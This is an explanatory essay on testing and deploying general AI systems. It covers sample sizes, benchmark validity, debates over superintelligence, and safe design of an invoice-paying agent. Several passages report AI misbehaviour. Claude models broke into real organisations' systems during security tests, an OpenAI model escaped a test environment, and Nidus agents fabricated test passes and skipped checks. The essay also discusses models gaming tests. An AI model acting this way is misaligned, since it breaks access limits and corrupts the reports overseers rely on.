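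The trials must be independent too. If the 3,000 invoices are 30 documents with 100 trivial variations of each, the firm may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials, which support a limit of only 10%. No random sample of ordinary invoices can represent a fraudster who keeps trying until one invoice fools the system. All these problems are worse for a system "for any task", because nobody knows what mixture of tasks to sample.

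### Whether a test measures what its name says

A large and representative sample still doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a set of multiple-choice questions called "legal reasoning" might mostly measure whether a model remembers textbooks. Asking three million such questions would make the score more precise, but it would still mostly measure memory.

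*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. A higher score on many of them might therefore reflect chance, or a skill other than the one in the benchmark's name.

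Khlaaf and West apply similar reasoning to defence, arguing that success on puzzles and other generic tasks cannot show that a model is fit for gathering intelligence or choosing targets. A test said to measure "general intelligence" needs the most evidence to support it, because its makers have to show that a limited set of tasks predicts performance on nearly all others. A deployer can avoid this difficulty by testing a model on the actual job, as Epoch AI did when it gave models its own staff's work.

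### Licences, hazard tests and limited uses

People do broad work without exhaustive tests, which suggests that Gebru and Torres ask too much of AI. A driving test lasts less than an hour, yet the licence is also valid in fog, on ice and in cities the driver has never seen. Medical students answer questions about a small fraction of the cases they will meet as doctors. Models are easier to test than people in some respects, since a firm can put a model through 3,000 trials in a day, far more than any job applicant would accept.

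A short test of a person works partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. A driver who copes well with one busy junction can usually cope with another. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The Astra models were strong at new games but weaker at real jobs, which supports this argument. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake in thousands of firms at once.

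Licensing also involves more than an exam. New doctors spend years under supervision, patients can sue them, and regulators can take their licences away. This reply shows that testing can be good enough without being exhaustive, but a deployer who relies on it needs an equivalent of the supervision as well as the exam.

Testers can also look for particular dangers without deciding whether a system is AGI. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,600 test cases for general-purpose AI agents, covering 124 categories of risk. Each case specifies a violation (such as exposing a password), a starting state for the agent's isolated test environment, and a program that checks afterwards whether the violation happened. The program examines what the agent did, not the agent's own account. All four products tested had substantial weaknesses, and the most demanding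 type of simulated attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on average.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can design appropriate tests for a general system. However, hazard tests can only justify withholding such a system, not show that it is safe for every use, because finding a danger is easier than ruling one out. One exposed password proves that an agent can expose passwords, whatever its scope. Passing all 1,600 cases would be little evidence about a danger that nobody had thought to include.

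Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in *Science* in 2024 that governance should prepare for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or it might do serious harm during the test. Both risks come from what the system can do, so narrowing its stated scope would not remove them.

For most present uses, the most practical answer is for the deployer to give a general model a limited job. A hospital might use it only to draft discharge letters and test those letters with its own doctors and records. This is close to what the critics want. Khlaaf and West write that assessments must address specific uses and contexts, and Gebru, quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems".

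But the hospital has to enforce the limits. If the software also lets nurses ask the model about drug doses, some will, and the tests of discharge letters won't cover the answers. Khlaaf and West add that a general model brings extra weaknesses into any job, including ones an attacker may have planted in its training data. Whether a narrower model would be safer is a question of design, but a deployer using a general one should at least remove the tools and permissions the job doesn't need.

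### An acceptance requirement for office work

Suppose a vendor tells a firm that its system "can do any office task". No test could confirm this, because the claim doesn't say which tasks, under what conditions or with how many mistakes. The firm can replace it with a requirement for one job:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Read each invoice and enter the sender, amount, due date and bank account in the payments system |
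| Conditions | Typed invoices in English, up to five pages long, from companies already on file. The system can prepare payments but not release them. All other invoices go to a clerk |
| Error limit | A wrong amount or bank account on no more than 0.5% of invoices, with 95% confidence |
| Sample size | 1,260 eligible invoices, chosen at random from the past year, with no more than two errors |
| Retest rule | Repeat the test with new invoices whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Check 50 random invoices a week, and return to checking all of them after two errors within twelve weeks |

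The 0.5% limit is the break-even error rate from the inspection model. A firm that loses more than $500 per mistake needs a stricter limit.

By the 3/n rule, 600 invoices without an error would be enough. But a good system could easily fail such a test through bad luck, so the firm may prefer a larger sample that allows a few errors. All three tests below give the same 95% confidence:

| Errors allowed | Invoices needed | Chance that a system with a true error rate of 0.1% passes |
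|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The firm must choose the test before it sees any results. If it starts with 600 invoices, finds an error and then extends the sample until the numbers look acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence. It should also keep the test invoices from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the system to them, and run a separate test with fraudulent invoices.

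The weekly checks guard against changes in the work itself, such as a new invoice format. They cover 600 invoices in twelve weeks. If the error rate has risen to 0.5%, the firm has about an 80% chance of seeing at least two errors in that time and going back to full checks. If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 12%.

A firm that wants to use the system for 40 tasks needs 40 such requirements. With similar limits, the firm would have to check about 50,000 results, which would cost roughly $100,000. Even then, if the system's error rate were exactly at the limit on every task, the system would pass about two of the 40 tests by luck. The firm can spread the cost by starting with the few tasks that take up most of its employees' time and leaving each of the others to its staff until the system has passed the test for that task.

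## Does talk of superintelligence draw effort away from failures happening now?

Testing a system one task at a time takes staff and money, and some critics say that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) draws both away. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted and disputed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were dangerous. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that such talk meant "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military AI that already helps kill people.

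The diversion claim is that attention, money or staff go to speculative risks when they would otherwise have gone to present ones. A fall in the share of spending on present risks is not enough to prove this. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety, including $60 million on present failures such as false answers and biased decisions. Forecasts of superintelligence alarm its directors, who raise the total to $150 million and spend $70 million of it on present failures. The share for present failures falls from 60% to 47%, but the amount rises by $10 million. If the company would otherwise have kept its old budget, the forecasts did not divert money from present failures.

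The claim comes in three versions, and any of them could be true without the others:

- The public version is that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- The political version is that lawmakers and regulators neglect present harms while they prepare for future ones.
- The organisational version is that companies and funders move staff, computing power or money from present harms to future ones.

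### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same.

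The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points. In the last and largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

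One result did point towards diversion. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small drop remains possible, but a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely.

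The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The results are also weak evidence about budgets, because a person can rate two risks as equally serious, but engineers' time has to be divided between them. For example, a director with ten engineers working on false answers in a medical product might read about AI-designed weapons and move three engineers to weapons tests, while worrying about false answers as much as before. A survey of the director's opinions would not detect that move.

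The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that talk of superintelligence doesn't distract individuals from current failures, but it leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Lawmakers' attention

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords has said apocalyptic fears about AI are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. Khlaaf and West think talk of existential risk helped to lower testing standards in defence.

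Hopes about AGI can distract politicians, just as fears can. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns that people are accepting higher energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis later. This is similar to a firm putting off work on AI checks because a better model is coming. Salvaggio's case that AGI was far off relied partly on a survey from early 2025 and now looks weak, but even if AGI arrives early, it might not solve the problems governments left for it.

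*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the diversion argument into premises and questions each causal step. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily reduce work on current harms. But it acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

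Governments can act on superintelligence and on present harms at the same time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a US body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It also reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that week, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Different offices did this work, so neither had to give up staff for the other. But we can't tell from one week what federal officials would have done about chatbots and children if they had been less concerned with superintelligence.

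### Who gains from claims about AGI

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) attributes the attention AGI receives to the way investors fund technology. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people are disappointed when a product falls short of its promise. "Deep hype" can last much longer because it relies on a promise that nobody can check now, that technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date.

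According to the paper, the vagueness of AGI and its movable arrival date suit venture capital firms, which back companies that may not make a profit for years. Investors can imagine many different products, and no deadline is ever clearly missed. Their money then makes the promise of AGI look more credible, which attracts more money. The paper's main example is OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up.

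Belsunces Gonçalves thinks warnings also draw attention away from algorithmic bias, environmental damage and job losses, while making the technology sound powerful and presenting its builders as responsible guardians. But the paper analyses statements by prominent supporters of AGI and doesn't measure attention or spending, so this shift in attention is a hypothesis. It is also hard to test, because the paper counts both hopeful and fearful statements as deep hype.

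By 2026 investors could consider current revenue as well as a distant promise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion.

ABC News suggests that warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring the companies public favour, influence before the US midterm elections, money from selling shares, and the chance to set their own safety rules. They could gain in these ways even if the warnings are true. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

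Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with the idea that fear of AI helps to sell shares. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, while the business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI. This suggests that Anthropic expected investors to respond more to the promise of powerful AI than to the threat. But prospectuses are cautious, and investors could also read the chief executive's much more alarming essays.

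Some people who make strong claims about AGI may not want more spending on either present or future risks. Greg Brockman, who welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", helped to finance Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin say the fund aims to discourage AI regulation. If it succeeded, rules on present harms could be weaker, even though no effort had moved to future harms.

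### AGI as a research goal

The pursuit of AGI could also weaken testing without anyone deciding to neglect present failures. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think AGI makes worse, three of which affect testing and safety priorities:

| Trap | How it works | Possible effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
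| Supercharging Bad Science | Researchers use vague concepts and don't say in advance what result would prove them wrong | A team reports that its model "understands" contracts, after a test that it could hardly have failed |
| Goal Lottery | Incentives or luck decide which goals people pursue, regardless of merit | Staff work on raising a famous benchmark score that predicts little about customers' tasks |
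| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions | Nobody chooses which uses to test first, so a hospital discovers the failures itself |

The last name comes from "technical debt", a programmer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. All three traps could leave a developer with many tests but little knowledge of how its product fails.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research. They don't compare teams that pursue AGI with teams that don't, and chasing benchmark scores is tempting whatever a company calls its goal. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, but argue that the word carries so much cultural weight that even a careful definition would feed hype. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of AGI, with computing power spread more evenly among them.

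### What developers publish about present harms

Developers' publications provide the most direct evidence of how they divide their effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Companies increasingly focused their research on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release, and focused less on bias. Only 4% of all company papers dealt with high-risk uses and failures after release, compared with 6% of university papers.

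The topics differed in a revealing way. These counts give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. Customers notice false answers and may leave, whereas misinformation mostly hurts people who pay the company nothing. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but don't test either cause. Commercial incentives fit the difference between these two topics better, since both are present harms and a focus on existential risk would be expected to draw effort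 away from both.

The counts are rough because they depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. The search for medical papers, for instance, used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. Companies also fix many failures without publishing anything.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models. Each report was scored from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The bias score fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters include only a few models, and the mix of developers changes, but the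 paper also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its most recent one.

These declines happened as talk of AGI grew, but the developers' staff gave other reasons. In ten interviews, one person said the political climate had made bias "something we downplay", and another called the environment "a touchy subject". Evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were legally required. Companies gave much more attention to hate speech and other sensitive content because it could embarrass them, and one interviewee said OpenAI and Anthropic in particular tested for it intensively.

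If talk of AGI were the main cause of weak reporting on present harms, the companies most committed to building AGI should report the least. Across the seven topics, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. But Mistral, whose leaders doubt extreme risks, averaged only 0.32. The companies differ in many other ways, and detailed reporting doesn't necessarily mean high spending. Reuel and colleagues also left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so the scores don't measure whether effort moved there.

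### Where present and future risks overlap

Some safeguards work against both present failures and the risks of more capable AI. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents could catch an agent that deletes a customer's files today or a stronger one that tries to escape human control later. It would not address a biased hiring tool or a data centre's water use, so a company that spent its whole safety budget on such monitoring would still neglect some present harms.

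*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can also make future disasters more likely. For example, AI-generated disinformation might make it harder for countries to cooperate during a pandemic. Reducing disinformation would then lessen a present harm and lower the risk of a future disaster.

The boundary between speculative and current threats moved in 2026 as models became more capable. ABC News includes "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the issues that talk of future threats diverts attention from. A few years earlier, an AI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems would have been a speculative threat. Work in 2023 that now looks like preparation for that danger could have looked like a diversion at the time. Whether a threat is speculative is therefore a poor guide to whether a company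 can safely ignore it for the next few years, although this doesn't make forecasts of extinction correct.

Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about superintelligence and those worried about current failures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, while 22.1% chose disinformation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth.

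Warnings may also attract money that would never have gone to present harms. Hashim and Irwin report that political funds campaigning for AI safety had become a major force by October 2026. Someone who donates out of fear of a catastrophe might otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention, or kept it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says donors still give much less to AI safety than to work on some other risks to society. Donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Coefficient Giving is looking for more donors, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

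A company can find the extra resources without taking them from work on present harms. In Gan's model, they come from customers or capability research. Real managers might find it easier to take staff from a small team that works on bias, but the model doesn't include that option.

### What nobody has measured

No leading developer appears to have published how it divides its safety staff, money or computing power between present failures and future dangers. Anthropic's estimate for July, reported by EconoTimes, was that all its safety work together used 6% of research and development compute. If the company split that 6% evenly between present and future risks, it could double the compute for future risks by reducing everything else from 94% to 91%, while keeping the compute for present failures the same.

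Dean and Larsen propose disclosures that would list the compute used for safeguard classifiers (software that screens requests and answers) separately from the compute used for research that doesn't aim to make models more capable. These figures still wouldn't separate present risks from future ones, because the same classifier can block both a request for help with a biological weapon and a request for help with self-harm.

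Similarly, a list of grants shows what a foundation supported, but not what it would have supported if it had been less worried about superintelligence.

A developer could use its own records to test whether talk of superintelligence diverts its safety staff from current failures. It would log the hours staff spend on each type of failure, and the number of failures customers report, for several months before and after its leaders adopt a shorter forecast for AGI. A drop in hours spent on false answers would be evidence of diversion if customers still reported as many of them and staff had moved to work on future dangers. The evidence would be stronger if a similar team, whose managers had not changed their forecast, kept its hours steady.

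## How does the description of an AI shape the way a system is built?

Engineers who build a product around an AI model have to decide what the model may do and what should happen when it makes a mistake. If they see the model as a general worker, they may give it a goal and broad access, as they would a trusted colleague. They are more likely to give the same model a fixed task and build safeguards around it if they see it as one component of a larger system.

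The builder's beliefs can affect:

- how wide a range of tasks the model handles
- which data and tools it can use
- which actions wait for a person's approval
- what checks its work, and how independent that check is
- which limits the surrounding software enforces, whatever the model does
- what happens to the work when the model fails

We have no experiment that gives engineers the same model described in different ways, so the evidence comes from comparing designs, measuring how well AI checks AI, and studying accidents in which software replaced other protections.

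### Two designs for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to handle the 1,000 invoices it receives each month. One team designs the agent as a general worker, while another treats the model as a component and starts from the requirement the system must meet on typed invoices before the firm accepts it.

| | General worker | Component with a fixed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deal with all invoices and any emails about them | Read typed English invoices from companies on file and draft payments |
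| Permissions | Send email, edit supplier records and pay from the firm's account | Read the invoice folder and write drafts |
| Human approval | When the agent decides to ask | A clerk releases each day's payments |
| Checking | The agent rereads its own work | An ordinary program compares each draft with the order and the supplier's record |
| Hard limit | An instruction not to pay more than $10,000 | The payment system refuses drafts above $10,000 |
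| Fallback | The agent tries another way | The invoice goes to a clerk, who can also switch the agent off |

A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the firm to say that the supplier's bank account has changed, then sends an invoice for $9,000. The general worker may update the supplier's record and pay. Rereading its work won't reveal the fraud, because the invoice now matches the record it changed. The component can't edit records, so the program finds that the accounts don't match and sends the invoice to a clerk. The clerk might also be fooled, but can phone the supplier to check.

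If the model misreads $128 as $1,280, the general worker pays the wrong amount unless it detects the mistake. In the other design, the draft doesn't match the order, so the system stops it.

Both designs pay for goods that never arrived, as long as the invoice matches a genuine order, because neither checks invoices against delivery records. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "requirement gap", a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. For example, a manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent pays its first refund over $1,000.

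The fixed scope also costs money. If a fifth of the invoices are handwritten, in French or otherwise out of scope, and a clerk spends $5 of working time on each, the firm pays $1,000 a month for work that the general agent would have done. If the general agent let through one extra $9,000 fraud a year, the loss would average $750 a month, and the agent would still be cheaper. With two such frauds a year, the loss would average $1,500 a month, and it would be more expensive.

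The firm can choose different columns for different rows. For example, it could let the agent read any invoice but not change bank details, which would block this fraud and still save much of the clerk's time. So the most dangerous effect of calling a model "general" may be that a firm gives it more permissions along with more tasks. Adding tasks also gives the firm more to test.

The difference between an instruction and a hard limit also matters in practice. Krentsel and colleagues describe security tests in which Anthropic's prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. In three of 141,006 runs, a misconfigured test environment did have a connection, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations while treating them as part of the exercise. A firm that ran a few thousand trials would probably not have seen this. Blocking the connection would have prevented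 the break-ins whatever the models did.

### Checkers that share the same blind spots

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 10. A second copy of the same model, which shares many of the agent's blind spots, might catch only 40% and leave 60. These rates are illustrative, but a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what they imply. If two models judge the same false claims, the share that both accept is

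p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the agent sees 1,000 fraudulent invoices and accepts 10% of them, which gives the 100 errors. The number left after a second model checks them depends on its own error rate and on the correlation:

| Checker's error rate | Correlation with the agent | Errors left, out of 100 |
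|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 60 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 29 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 models, using simple classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The last row of the table shows why a more accurate checker can be a better choice than one that is merely different.

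A firm can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It could ask two models whether an invoice's bank account matches the one on file and, separately, whether it differs. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. But if both models answer both questions wrongly, their answers are consistent and the firm can't detect the error this way.

Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models.

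Adding more checkers helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by a standard formula the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

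Adding a second model helped in an experiment with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the material, caught 64 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than self-review. Song used software to decide whether a review had found an error and did not check its decisions by hand, so the exact totals are uncertain.

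How well a checker finds faults can depend on what it sees as well as on which model it is. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five models to write tests for faulty programs. Tests that a model wrote after its own faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers kept only faults that were hard to find. In Song's experiment, by contrast, starting a new session did not significantly change how well Claude reviewed its own work. This may be because a reviewer in a new session still reads the flawed work, while Konstantinou's models wrote the better tests without seeing any code.

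A program that compares two account numbers is the most independent check on the invoice agent and one of the cheapest. It won't miss errors for the same reasons a language model might, but it can't catch a wrong number in the supplier's record.

### The Therac-25

Engineers were replacing independent protection with software long before language models existed. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died.

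The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had separate circuits to monitor its electron beam and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL relied more on software for this work in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The Therac-20 had the same software error that investigators linked to two of the Therac-25 overdoses, but Leveson and Turner write that its interlocks limited the consequences, and it injured nobody. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is strong evidence that the interlocks mattered.

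AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. AECL later told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that it meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had passed without a failure, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit of only one failure per 900 hours.

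Confidence also slowed the response to the accidents. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL said an overdose was impossible and suggested the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later it overdosed another patient. Leveson and Turner report that the US Food and Drug Administration demanded a hardware interlock in 1987, and AECL also added a circuit to shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

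The case supports one part of the argument about framing, that builders who trust a component too much may remove the protection that would have contained its failures. But AECL had not described its software as intelligent, and trust may not have been the main reason for its decision. Leveson and Turner say that companies drop hardware interlocks to save money or because they have more faith in software. Leveson and Turner could not get details of how AECL developed the Therac-25. They also blame poor software engineering and weak follow-up of early reports, and warn against attributing any accident to a single cause.

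Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that engineers still often replaced hardware backups with software in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. This is her judgement after 30 years of studying software-related accidents, not a count of designs.

### Uber's test car

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not identified her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic collision avoidance, but Uber's software had disabled it. The remaining protection was a safety driver, who was watching a television programme on her phone.

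The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and doing too little about "automation complacency", the loss of attention in people monitoring a machine that usually works. The website Visual Expert, which lists these findings, calls the board's emphasis on the driver surprising, because research shows that even short periods of monitoring automation make people less alert.

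The Uber crash shows the danger of replacing an independent safeguard with a bored person, but it is weaker evidence about framing than the Therac-25. The official report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), calls the driving system "developmental", and Uber kept a safety driver in the car, so Uber evidently knew the system was unfinished. It could also have had a technical reason to disable Volvo's software, since two systems that can brake the same car may interfere with each other.

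### Rival views of good design

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think talk of superintelligence leads people to choose the wrong protections. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world. They argue that people who expect superintelligence concentrate on alignment because those people doubt anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining dangerous power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt alignment will work but think engineers can limit an AI's power.

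Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that other industries already use. Under "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task needs. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, fail-safes return it to a safe state after a fault, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour audits and monitoring, but not human approval of every action. They expect such approval to become a rubber stamp, or systems that require it to lose out to cheaper, less safe ones. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports the worry about rubber-stamping.

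The essay recommends that governments pursue resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody predicted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published later in 2025, adds that resilience is important for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, and that "normal" does not mean predictable.

The essay also argues that the market often rewards safety. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads in self-driving cars, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. But the essay compares only four companies, and they differed in more than their attitude to safety.

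People who expect superintelligence can reply that ordinary controls will fail against a system that is better than its builders at finding flaws, so they want stronger containment and a model whose aims would keep it safe even if containment failed. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports them, because OpenAI's model escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the test environment's software. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because outside analysts cited by Krentsel and colleagues found that the environment allowed outgoing connections and that the model could reach working passwords or keys. Good security practice should prevent both. The two sides disagree mainly about how long such practice will be enough.

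Some engineers object to both kinds of protection on practical grounds. They think scaffolding, the software developers build around a model, isn't worth the effort because the next model won't need it. Suppose a team writes code to split long invoices into single pages because its model makes mistakes on longer documents. The next model reads 50 pages without difficulty, and the splitting now causes errors where a table runs across two pages. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which shows how much the surrounding software can limit a strong model's performance.

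A payment limit is scaffolding that stays useful even when the model improves, because the limit caps the loss from any cause, including a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

For the invoice agent, all three groups could therefore accept much the same design. Narayanan and Kapoor would describe keeping the agent away from supplier records as least privilege. Someone who expects superintelligence could see it as a modest form of containment, and an engineer who expects a better model could keep the restriction when the model changes. People with different views of AI can also agree on policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls their view of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong" but says that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

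There is less agreement about testing a model that can find unknown security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would still begin with isolation and monitoring, while someone who expects superintelligence might wait for better evidence about the model's aims before running the test.

### Verification outside the model

Some software developers now enforce their rules with a separate program, so that they don't have to trust an AI agent to follow them. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes how agents based on three families of models wrote a 100,000-line system under such a program. The program checks every change before saving it and rejects, for example, a finished feature that has no tests or a requirement that no part of the design meets.

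Instructions alone had not stopped agents from fabricating evidence. Gorinevski counted 78 incidents, including one in which an agent recorded a pass for features it had never tested. Gorinevski then changed the system so that the separate program ran the tests and recorded the results, and agents could no longer report a pass without a test. Another agent kept skipping checks before an expensive step in chip design, wasting $100 to $150 each time the step failed, until the program blocked it from continuing without them.

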